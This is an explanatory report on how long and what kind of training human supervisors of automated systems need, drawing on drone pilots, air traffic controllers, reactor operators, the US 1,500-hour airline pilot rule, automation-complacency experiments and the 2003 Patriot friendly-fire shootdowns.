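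Drone pilots can train faster mainly because they have less to learn. They don't need to fly aerobatics or close formation, or cope with high acceleration. On many missions, a crew near the airfield has handled take-off and landing, and another crew has flown the rest by satellite link. The Air Force also had reason to prefer a shorter course, because it needed more drone crews than it could easily supply from its other pilots.

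The comparison is therefore between two different jobs. It shows that people can learn to operate a highly automated aircraft without first completing a fighter pilot's training, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in training time comes from automation.

### Tower simulators

The FAA (2025) claims in a press release that simulators cut training time at airport towers by 27%, and by 21% for controllers who had already certified at another facility. It attributes the 27% figure to a 2021 study, which it doesn't name. Without the study, readers can't tell whether the two groups of trainees were comparable, or whether the percentages refer to hours of practice or to calendar time.

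*Evaluation of an Out-of-the-Window Air Traffic Control Tower Simulation for Controller Training* describes a 1994 evaluation of a new simulator at Chicago's O'Hare airport. The ten trainees who used it were learning to direct departing aircraft on the ground. Three screens stood in for the tower windows, and each 50-minute session included 30 to 90 aircraft.

The simulator group certified on this position in 25% fewer days than earlier trainees, but with only 5% fewer hours of training. The evaluation suggests that the simulator had taught them to work faster, so they could handle heavier or more complex traffic in the real tower and fit more hours of training into each day. If so, the simulator saved calendar time mostly by reducing the wait for suitable traffic. Supervisors also rated the group higher on all eight skills they assessed.

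The evidence is thin, however. The evaluation covered only ten trainees and had no comparison group training without the simulator at the same time, so other changes at O'Hare could have affected the result. It also lists days and hours to certification among its "post-simulation" measures, which suggests that these figures exclude time in the simulator. If so, the reduction in total training time was smaller than 25%, and trainees may even have trained for longer overall.

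Nearly two decades later, in 2013, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still had no system for measuring the effect of its simulators, though FAA staff considered them invaluable. The agency kept training data in at least six separate systems, none of which held a controller's full record.

Trainees can also lose time travelling to a simulator. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry concepts for next-generation tower simulation training systems* reports that the FAA has 111 simulators for 264 towers, and that travel to other sites contributes to delays in certification. The agency plans to install improved simulators at 102 sites by May 2028. These are tower simulators, so they will do little to shorten training at en route centres, where training times rose most.

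### Lighter licensing for advanced reactors

US rules now allow lighter operator licensing at some reactors that don't depend on people for safety. The new framework, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Companies can still use the older routes instead, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains.

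The main change for operators is a category called generally licensed reactor operators. Under the older system, the NRC licenses each operator individually for a particular plant. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, without individual applications. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says that this option is open to certain facilities, particularly those that need no human action to carry out their core safety functions. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* adds that the rule allows for the possibility of smaller crews and remote operation.

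Some reactor designs rely on passive safety, in which natural processes such as gravity or the circulation of warm fluid cool the core without pumps or operators. Operators of these reactors may need less practice at emergency cooling, which is a large part of what a conventional operator learns. The reasoning is that an operator's mistake in an emergency matters less to public safety if the reactor will shut down and cool itself regardless.

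But a lighter licence may not shorten training, because the operator still has to run the plant and the owner will want someone who can avoid expensive shutdowns. The rule has been in force for less than six months, so there is no useful record of training times yet.

Under the older rules, the owner of a new plant can also ask to run it with fewer licensed operators than the regulations normally require, but the NRC expects enough evidence on the record to support each request.

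### What makes training longer or shorter

Sophisticated systems tend to lengthen training when their parts interact. Suppose a system has five subsystems with three modes each. A trainee who learns them separately has 15 modes to learn. But if each subsystem can affect every other, there are ten pairs with nine combinations of modes each, or 90 combinations. A sixth subsystem adds three modes and 45 combinations. Most combinations will be harmless, and good training would concentrate on the harmful ones, but someone has to identify them first.

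Automation can also lengthen training by letting one person supervise more machines. Some small reactors share a control room, so an operator may have to watch several at once. The NRC says the job analysis for such a plant must cover tasks specific to running multiple units, in normal operation and in emergencies. Each reactor may be simpler than a conventional one, but the operator also has to learn how to divide attention between them and what to do if two have problems at the same time.

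Automating manual work shortens training only if people no longer need the manual skill. Airline pilots still have to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects, so airlines can't drop hand-flying from the course. A drone that loses its link to the pilot can follow a route programmed in advance. The pilot has to plan that route but can't fly the drone by hand while the link is down. Passive safety can also reduce training, because the operator no longer has to provide the backup.

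Simulators give trainees more practice in a given time without changing the job itself. They help most when trainees would otherwise have to wait for the right conditions, such as heavy traffic, and less when a shortage of instructors causes the delay.

A single upgrade can have several of these effects. The FAA plans to give controllers electronic versions of the paper strips that carry flight details, and a way to exchange text messages with pilots. It expects the new tools to reduce workload and errors. If the tools completely replace the paper strips and some of the radio calls, new controllers may have less to learn. But if controllers need the old methods as a backup, trainees will have to learn both the old and new methods, and how to switch between them during an outage.

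## Does longer training make a better supervisor?

Practice helps most at the start and less with each further hour, and it only helps if the trainee practises the part of the job that matters. Among people already working, time in the job only weakly predicts performance. In the best-known attempt to improve safety by adding hours, the US requires new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flight time, but studies haven't shown that the extra hours make them better pilots. Training can instead end when the trainee meets a standard, though how well this works depends on how good the test is.

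### The learning curve

Psychologists describe the effect of practice with a learning curve. The classic form is a power law, in which the time a person takes on trial n, or the error they make, is:

T(n) = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the time or error on the first trial, and b sets how fast it falls with practice. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of missing a fault on the first trial, and b is 0.3 (both numbers are invented). Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, ten times the practice roughly halves the error, so the chance of a miss falls to about 20% by the tenth trial.

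| Trials | Chance of missing a fault | Average gain per trial since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | |
| 10 | 20% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.006 points |

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that individual people follow an exponential curve instead, T(n) = a × e^(−cn), where c is the learning rate. On this curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining error. A trainee who started at 40% and reached 20% on the tenth trial would reach 10% on the nineteenth and 5% on the twenty-eighth. In practice people don't keep improving at that rate forever, so researchers usually add a floor that the error can't fall below.

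They attributed the power law to averaging across people. Suppose two trainees both start with a 40% error rate, and one halves hers every five trials while the other halves his every 50. Their average error rate takes about 13 trials to halve and another 37 to halve again. Learning appears to slow down in the average, although neither trainee's learning rate has changed.

Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, accept this explanation but also question the exponential curve, because people sometimes improve slowly at first and then more quickly. An exponential curve with an initial delay fitted best in most of the kinds of experiment they analysed. Their data are response times, so the result may not apply to errors in a control room.

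The choice of curve affects when to stop training. If learning follows a power law, the trainee keeps improving, so the employer should stop when another hour of training costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. That point comes much later for a reactor than for software that sorts invoices. If learning follows an exponential curve with a floor, the trainee eventually almost stops improving, and further practice on the same task is wasted. If learning starts after a delay, an employer might give up on a slow starter just before they improve.

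Both formulas measure practice by the number of trials of a single task. Extra hours with a smoothly running system therefore do little to improve a supervisor's skill at handling failures, unless an instructor deliberately introduces failures.

### Experience and job performance

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that experience is modestly linked to performance at work. *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quiñones, Ford and Teachout, 1995) found an average correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.43 in studies that measured the amount of experience, such as how many times a person had done a task. This is a good reason to count how many times trainees practice a task as well as how many months they train.

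Work experience gained before joining the organisation predicts much less. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience*, found that it had correlations of 0.06 with job performance and 0.11 with performance in training. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in job performance between people.

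Time in a job includes a lot of routine work, so it may be a poor measure of practice. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) instead pooled studies of deliberate practice, meaning structured activity done to improve. It accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance at games and about a fifth in music and sport, but only around 1% or less in professions. The share was also lower for less predictable tasks, falling from 24% for highly predictable activities such as running to 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

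Most of the people in studies of work have already learned the job, so they are on the flat part of the learning curve, where even large differences in practice produce small differences in skill. These numbers therefore don't mean that training is useless. A comparison between a qualified reactor operator and an untrained person would show a much larger difference. The meta-analyses are better evidence on whether a fifth year of practice adds much to a fourth than on whether initial training helps.

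### When experience produces skill

Some people learn a great deal from experience, but others mainly become more confident. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines why. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that experience builds expertise under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have an adequate chance to learn those cues through practice with prompt, clear feedback.

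Regularity and feedback are separate conditions, but feedback is of little use without regularity. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. If the same alarm precedes a serious fault one day and nothing the next, telling an operator the outcome each time won't teach them much.

In ordinary traffic, aircraft move predictably, and an air traffic controller can see within a minute or two whether her instruction has kept two of them apart. A radiologist who checks the results of software that looks for bleeding in head scans gets slower and less reliable feedback. If he wrongly accepts a result of no bleeding, he may find out days later when the patient returns, or never. After five years he will have seen thousands of scans, but he may have learned about very few of his own mistakes.

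Rare failures make both conditions harder to meet. Even if a failure gives regular warning signs, a supervisor who has seen it only once or never has had no chance to learn them. When nothing goes wrong on a shift, careful and inattentive supervisors get the same feedback.

### The 1,500-hour rule

The US 1,500-hour rule is a useful test of whether more experience makes a better supervisor, because Congress imposed it on a whole profession at once. It followed a crash on February 12, 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When the aircraft warned of a stall, the captain repeatedly pulled back on the controls instead of pushing forward, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Both pilots were tired and had been chatting during a part of the flight when the rules forbid it.

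In 2010, Congress raised the entry requirements for airline first officers, and FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the new requirements into effect. Airlines could previously hire first officers with a commercial certificate, which took about 250 hours of flying. First officers now need an airline transport certificate, which requires 1,500 hours and, normally, a minimum age of 23.

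The hours must also include 500 of cross-country flight, 100 at night and 75 on instruments, according to Perkinson (2026) in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*. Former military pilots need only 750 hours in total, fewer than even graduates of approved aviation degrees need.

The crash was an odd basis for the 1,500-hour rule, since the captain had about 3,400 hours by then and the first officer over 2,200. The rule would have delayed the captain's hiring, because he joined Colgan with about 625 hours. Accounts differ on whether it would have delayed the first officer's. She said on the cockpit recording that she had 1,600 hours before she joined, but Flight Safety Foundation cites an FAA notice that put her below 1,500.

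The accident investigators made 25 new recommendations, none about the number of hours. They found other problems, such as the captain's failed flight tests, some of which he had hidden from the airline.

According to The Air Current, the FAA judged that the changes to pilot qualification would together have made the Colgan crash about 35% less likely. It also identified four accidents from the previous decade, which killed two people in total, that the extra experience might have made about 55% less likely. These were judgements about individual accidents, and when the FAA looked for a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents, it didn't find one. But Congress had already written the number into law.

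### Flight hours and results in airline training

If each hour in the air counted as one practice trial, with b at 0.3, going from 250 to 1,500 hours would cut a pilot's errors by about 42%. Going on to 3,000 would cut the remaining errors by about 19%. On this curve, extra hours should help a bit, even late on, provided that pilots practise the right things.

The main research on this question is the Pilot Source Study, a series that compares new airline pilots' backgrounds with their performance in airline training. For *Pilot Source Study 2018*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020) collected the records of 9,776 pilots whom five regional airlines hired between 2015 and 2018. The table shows how many completed their training, excluding those still in training.

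| Pilots | Completed training |
|---|---|
| All | 89% |
| 750 to 999 flight hours | 95.7% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 flight hours | 94.0% |
| Aged 21 to 25 when hired | 96.3% |
| Graduated 0 to 5 years before hiring | 94.6% |
| Graduated 31 to 35 years before hiring | 55.7% |

Pilots with fewer hours did better, but this may reflect their background and age rather than their hours. Under the rule, only pilots from the military or an approved degree course can join an airline with fewer than 1,500 hours. They have been through selective or structured training, and the degree graduates are mostly young. Pilots with more hours include career changers who may not have been in a classroom for decades. In the study, age predicted completion better than flight hours did.

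The study therefore doesn't show how someone with 800 hours from an ordinary flying school would do. It is even less informative about someone with 250 hours, because nobody could legally join with so few.

Completing a course isn't the same as flying safely either. The researchers came closest to measuring the real job when they counted pilots who needed far more supervised flying on passenger flights than was normal at their airline. Total flight hours made no significant difference, but pilots who had failed earlier flight tests needed more supervised flying.

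Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Pilot Source Study 2015*, compared pilots whom airlines hired before and after the law. The later group had almost twice as many hours but did worse:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours | 1,597 | 3,071 |
| Completed training | 93.4% | 83.6% |
| Average extra training sessions | 0.52 | 1.20 |

The airlines' later recruits also had different backgrounds. Fewer had aviation degrees, and some were former lawyers, estate agents or mechanics. Courses changed over the same years, and several training managers told the researchers that theirs were still getting longer. The completion figures may not be reliable, because the 2018 study gives a non-completion rate of 11% for the later group, while the table implies 16%.

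The 2015 comparison fits the learning curve better in one respect. Before the law, pilots who needed no extra training had slightly more flight hours on average than those who did (1,647 against 1,439). After the law, they had slightly fewer (2,896 against 3,103). Perhaps hours helped a little when many recruits had few, and stopped helping once nearly everybody had plenty. But any effect was tiny, since flight hours and an accredited flying degree together explained less than 1% of the variation in extra training.

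Studies from before the law conflict, though they should be the most informative because airlines could still hire pilots with few flight hours. In the 2010 study, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed the least extra training. In the 2012 study, at seven other airlines, this group needed more, and pilots with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best.

The results of the whole series also warrant caution. Pilots reported their own hours, often in job applications that they never updated. The sponsors of the 2018 study included the regional airlines' trade association and the aviation college at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but both groups had something to gain from the result, since airlines want to hire more easily and colleges benefit when their graduates get a shorter route.

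### Keeping the rule or changing it

The pilots' union, ALPA, wants to keep the rule and points to the safety record. Perkinson, writing for the union, says that nearly 1,100 people died in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the rule, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024.

The improvement is real and very large, but the rule can't account for all of it. The count starts in 2010, and the 1,500-hour requirement took effect only in August 2013. The same law also introduced limits on fatigue, better checks on pilots' records and safety management systems. FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added training in stall recovery, manual flying and monitoring, which addresses what went wrong at Colgan much more directly. Fatal accidents are also so rare that one or two crashes can change the figures a lot. There were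 two in 2025, just after the union's comparison ends.

A better argument for the rule, suggested by The Air Current, is that it made qualified pilots scarce, which gave them more power to refuse unsafe work. Colgan's first officer earned less than $16,000 in her first year and flew while ill, partly because calling in sick would have meant paying for a hotel. First officers at regional airlines started on about $21 per flight hour in 2009, and two airlines later raised that to $90. A pilot who can afford a hotel room and is hard to replace may well be safer. But if the rule works this way rather than by improving skill, higher pay and stricter rest rules could achieve the same thing without the extra hours.

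Critics say the rule counts hours regardless of what the pilot learns in them. AVweb's *ATP Flight School Shortens Training Timeline* reports that one large US school now takes beginners through their certificates in about nine months. Graduates then work as flight instructors to build their hours. An instructor may get very good at watching another person fly and stepping in, which is useful preparation for supervising, or may spend a year circling the same small airfield in good weather, and the logbook would show the same hours either way.

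In 2022, Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots can. It argued that it could train them for airline work from the beginning. The FAA refused. A trial approval with careful records could have provided some of the evidence the debate lacks.

Bryan Bedford, Republic's chief executive at the time, now runs the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) quotes his earlier view that the rule "does nothing to further the goal of increased flight safety". Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025) reported that he declined to commit to keeping it at his confirmation hearing in June 2025. By December he was telling senators that he fully supported it in combination with structured training.

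Nobody has yet shown that 1,500 hours produces better pilots than 1,000 hours with good instruction, or that 250 hours is enough in the American system.

### Minimum hours or a required standard

The alternative to a minimum number of hours is competency-based training, which continues until the trainee meets a set standard. The FAA's committee on training hours recommended this approach. US airlines can already use it under the agency's Advanced Qualification Program, which replaces fixed hours with training and testing to proficiency.

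The argument for it is that people learn at different speeds. The table below compares the invented trainee from earlier, who starts with a 40% chance of missing a fault, with one who learns faster and one who learns more slowly.

| Learning rate (b) | Chance of a miss after 100 trials | Trials needed to get down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 10% | About 100 |
| 0.2 | 16% | About 1,000 |

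Supervisors who all train for the same length of time end up with unequal skill. Training them to a fixed standard instead makes their skill similar, but one person then needs 30 times as much practice as another. An employer would probably stop training the slowest person long before the thousandth trial.

Minimum hours keep employers from skimping on training, and inspectors can easily check them against a logbook. They also expose trainees to conditions that a test may leave out, such as a full winter's weather.

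A standard is harder to enforce because tests are noisy. Suppose a trainee must catch at least four out of five faults on a simulator. Someone who catches 60% of faults on average will pass about a third of the time, and has a 71% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. With 20 faults and the same 80% pass mark, they would pass a single attempt only 5% of the time, while someone who catches 90% of faults would pass 96% of the time. A reliable test therefore needs many faults, which makes it long and expensive. It also doesn't measure how well trainees catch kinds of fault that the examiners didn't include.

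Few studies directly compare the two approaches. Some airlines in the 2018 pilot study used the Advanced Qualification Program and others trained the traditional way, but Smith and colleagues pooled the results instead of comparing them.

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Mastery Learning for Health Professionals Using Technology-Enhanced Simulation*, Cook, Brydges and colleagues (2013) reviewed mastery courses, in which trainees had to reach a set standard before moving on. Only three studies compared these trainees' skills with those of people on other simulation courses. On average, the mastery trainees scored 1.17 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put a typical mastery trainee ahead of nearly 90% of the other group. But the mastery courses also took longer, so some of the benefit may have come from more practice. The finding supports training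 to a standard, but not as a way to save time.

### Experienced controllers and selection

The evidence that experience helps seems much stronger in air traffic control. The National Academies report that 81% of the experienced controllers the FAA hired had certified by fiscal year 2022, and another 11% were still in training. Among people who came through the academy from 2019, 46% had certified at en route centres and 55% at airport facilities.

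Part of the gap comes from where people work. Most experienced hires come from the military, which has no equivalent of the centres, and the FAA has sent only 30 experienced hires to a centre since 2015. A fair comparison therefore covers only airport facilities, where the gap is 26 points.

Experienced hires also skip the academy, where 32% of the 2019 recruits for airport facilities failed. Of every 100 of those recruits, 68 reached a facility and 55 of those certified. Their success rate at the facility was therefore 81%, the same as for the experienced hires.

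Selection could account for the whole gap, because the FAA's figures include candidates who failed its own training but not those who failed the military's. The academy removes weak candidates before they reach a facility, and the military has presumably removed its own before they apply to the FAA.

Experience probably helps somewhat. The two groups joined in different years, and more of the experienced hires who certified did so at the hardest airport facilities (11% versus 7%). Experienced people who went straight to a higher-level airport facility certified in about 2.5 years, with an 80% success rate. Controllers who started at a small facility and moved up took about five years to reach the same point, but they spent nearly two of those years working as certified controllers in between.

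To separate the effects of selection from those of training, the FAA would need to know how well its aptitude test predicts who will certify. It checked the current test against supervisors' ratings of 1,380 working controllers and the final exam results of 620 academy students. In 2023, auditors found that too few test-takers had finished training to show whether the test predicted success on the job. The FAA is replacing the test and expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2026. The National Academies recommend that it evaluate the new test against trainee attrition.

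## What must training contain so that a supervisor catches rare failures?

Training must expose supervisors to rare failures, because a reliable system fails too seldom for them to learn on the job. In experiments, people who had experienced a few failures checked an automated system more carefully than people who had only been told it could fail. But the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of failure they had experienced, and a few people still missed a fault after looking directly at the evidence for it.

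### How long a trainee waits for a failure

Suppose an AI system processes insurance claims and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. If errors occur independently at a rate p, a trainee who checks n claims has this chance of meeting at least one error:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, or 3,000 claims. At 200 claims a week, that takes 15 weeks.

| Failure rate | Cases for a 95% chance of meeting one failure | Time at 200 cases a week |
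|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 29 years |

Each time the developer makes the system ten times more reliable, the trainee has to wait ten times as long to see it fail.

Seeing one failure also gives a trainee very little practice. If the system fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a trainee needs about 15,700 cases, or a year and a half, to have a 95% chance of seeing ten failures. If the system fails in five equally common ways at the same overall rate, the trainee needs about 23,000 cases, or over two years, to have a 95% chance of seeing each type at least once.

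These figures assume that the trainee notices every failure. If she catches only 60% and nobody reviews her work, she needs about 5,000 cases instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching one. She also takes the errors she misses for correct decisions, so the system seems more reliable to her than it is.

An employer sees far more failures than any one supervisor does. Suppose a firm has 50 supervisors, each checking 200 cases a week, and its system fails in 1 case in 10,000. The firm has about one failure a week, but each supervisor meets only about one a year. The firm can save these failures and use them in a training course. If one training case in ten is a failure, a trainee could see 50 failures in 500 cases, or ten examples of each of five kinds. That would take two and a half weeks at 200 cases a week. In live work, a supervisor would need nearly five years on average to meet 50 failures,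 even if the system failed in 1 case in 1,000.

A collection of past failures contains only those that somebody noticed. The hardest to spot are the most likely to be missing, so instructors also have to look for errors among accepted cases or create failures in a simulator.

### Warning trainees about failures and letting them meet some

Researchers in Berlin used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to test whether it is enough to warn trainees that an automated system can fail. Automation kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a part failed, a computer aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. While also handling two side tasks, the operator could check the aid by clicking on individual readings, which each stayed visible for ten seconds.

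In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the instructions. The students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they had an hour's practice with a diagnostic aid, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid did not respond to two of the ten faults, and the experimenters went over these students' records with them after each 20-minute block to make sure they had noticed these failures.

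Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

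The groups were very small, and the percentages for the first fault correspond to 2 of 11 people in one group and 8 of 10 in the other. But a difference that large would rarely arise by chance, and it came from an hour of practice that included just two failures.

By the second missed alarm, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared, presumably because the warned students had now experienced a failure too. So people can learn this lesson at work if their employer can tolerate their missing the first failure, which is probably the case in an office that sorts invoices but is not the case in a nuclear plant.

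The wrong diagnosis fooled 74% of the students, split almost equally between the two groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught them to watch for faults when the aid gave no alarm, but it hadn't made them more suspicious of its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, by contrast, trainees who met wrong diagnoses went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

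Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the automation performs. A radiologist who supervises software that detects bleeding in head scans would therefore need to practise on scans where the software misses a bleed and scans where it flags one that isn't there. If she practises only on false flags, she may still trust the software too much when it reports nothing.

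### How long the effect lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same kind of simulation to test whether people relax again after a run of correct diagnoses. The study divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Each group then received either five correct diagnoses in a row over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted the final diagnosis.

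| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met a wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Had not met one | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |

The early failure also reduced the students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for trust to recover. Over the two hours, students who had met the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, so their checking didn't decline in the same way as their trust. An employer who surveys supervisors about their trust in a system may therefore learn little about how carefully they check it.

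Two hours is short, though, and 20 correct diagnoses are few. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a supervisor would see an average of 999 correct outputs between failures. The two students who accepted the final diagnosis after the longer run may have done so because the effect had started to wear off, or by chance.

Even among students who had never seen the aid fail, the wrong diagnosis fooled only 20% in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, against 74% in the 2008 one. One possible reason is that they admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. Someone who can't find a fault without the aid gains little from knowing that it can be wrong.

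### Practising without knowing what will happen

Trainees also have to recognise failures they haven't been told to expect. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had practised throughout their careers, such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and consistently when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Training had apparently taught them to pass the check better than it had taught them to handle the emergency.

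Crews have had the same difficulty in real incidents. In 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after ice disrupted its airspeed readings and the crew did not understand what was happening. At least 13 other Airbus crews had already lost their airspeed readings in this way. Four of those crews didn't recognise the problem and two mistook it for a different one. None of the 13 connected the loss of airspeed readings with the correct response.

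A team in the Netherlands tried to train pilots for surprise by making practice less predictable. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. They practised 14 short flights with either an engine failure or a jammed rudder. For half of the pilots, the instructors mixed the two failures and varied the wind and the timing of the failure. At the start of each pair of flights, the instructors told these pilots only that something would go wrong. The other pilots practised one failure at a time, repeated the same flights, and knew in advance what would fail.

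Both groups then had to take off from a new airport and fly a circuit. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately but had never had to land with both at once.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
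| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |

Both groups flew for about half an hour in practice, so the difference came from how they spent that time. The pilots with the varied flights took longer to name the fault during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by that speed would have chosen the less effective one.

Varied practice helped the pilots apply what they knew about engines and rudders to a new situation, but there was no clear sign that it made them better at diagnosing faults in general. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a problem that neither group had practised. The pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The experimenters ran the tests soon after practice, so the results don't show how long the skill lasts.

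### Lapses of attention

Teaching people how a system fails doesn't guarantee that they will be paying attention when it does. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who also worked on the Berlin experiments, reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that automation complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, in which people rely on a decision aid instead of looking for information themselves.

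In an experiment with mammograms, a computer's wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, although the less experienced ones were more likely to follow them. In another study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported.

People are also more likely to miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. The task was equally easy to understand in both cases, so more instruction on what a tool looks like would hardly have helped.

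Some students in the 2010 Berlin experiment checked the relevant readings but didn't take them in. Eleven of the 88 accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't checked all the relevant readings. The other five had, but four of those five couldn't correctly describe what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. Counting mouse clicks or requiring people to open every reading wouldn't have caught this.

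However, the same experiments show that exposure to failures can change what people pay attention to. The students who had experienced missed alarms checked more readings than the others, despite having the same side tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the review. In simple practice with a reliable aid, people see mostly correct outputs and learn that skipping a check rarely causes harm, while experiencing a failure teaches them that it can.

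Training can therefore make lapses less frequent, but it can't eliminate them. The firm with 50 supervisors has about 52 failures a year. If the 2010 results applied there, the supervisors would accept about 11 of the 52 wrong outputs if none of them had met a failure before, and about two if they all had. The real numbers could be quite different, since the experiment involved students and lasted a few hours, but a firm that can't tolerate two missed failures a year needs other safeguards as well as training.

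Employers can also make failures less rare by staging some. Some airport security scanners occasionally add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets during long stretches when there were few. The same method could work for people who check AI systems, as long as no staged error reaches a customer or patient.

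A second supervisor is another safeguard, but it may help less than expected because, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If two people each miss 5% of failures, both will miss the same failure only 1 time in 400, provided their misses are independent. If they trust the same system for the same reasons, they will tend to miss the same failures.

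### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows what can happen when crews have to supervise automation without enough preparation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. About ten days later, they shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the Patriot system in the late 1970s and helped to investigate the shootdowns, gives the fullest explanation of how the Army had prepared the crews. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An inattentive operator is therefore much more dangerous in automatic mode.

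Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower altitudes, which are full of aircraft and other objects that a computer can mistake for missiles. The Army originally advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was impressed with the system and increasingly relied on it. Hawley warned about the risks in a 1992 paper, but says it had no effect.

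After the Tornado was lost in 2003, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then interference produced a false missile track on the radar. The officer directing the units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

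Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought he had enough information to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because, in his view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, while the Army had naively trusted the automation and hadn't prepared them to oversee it.

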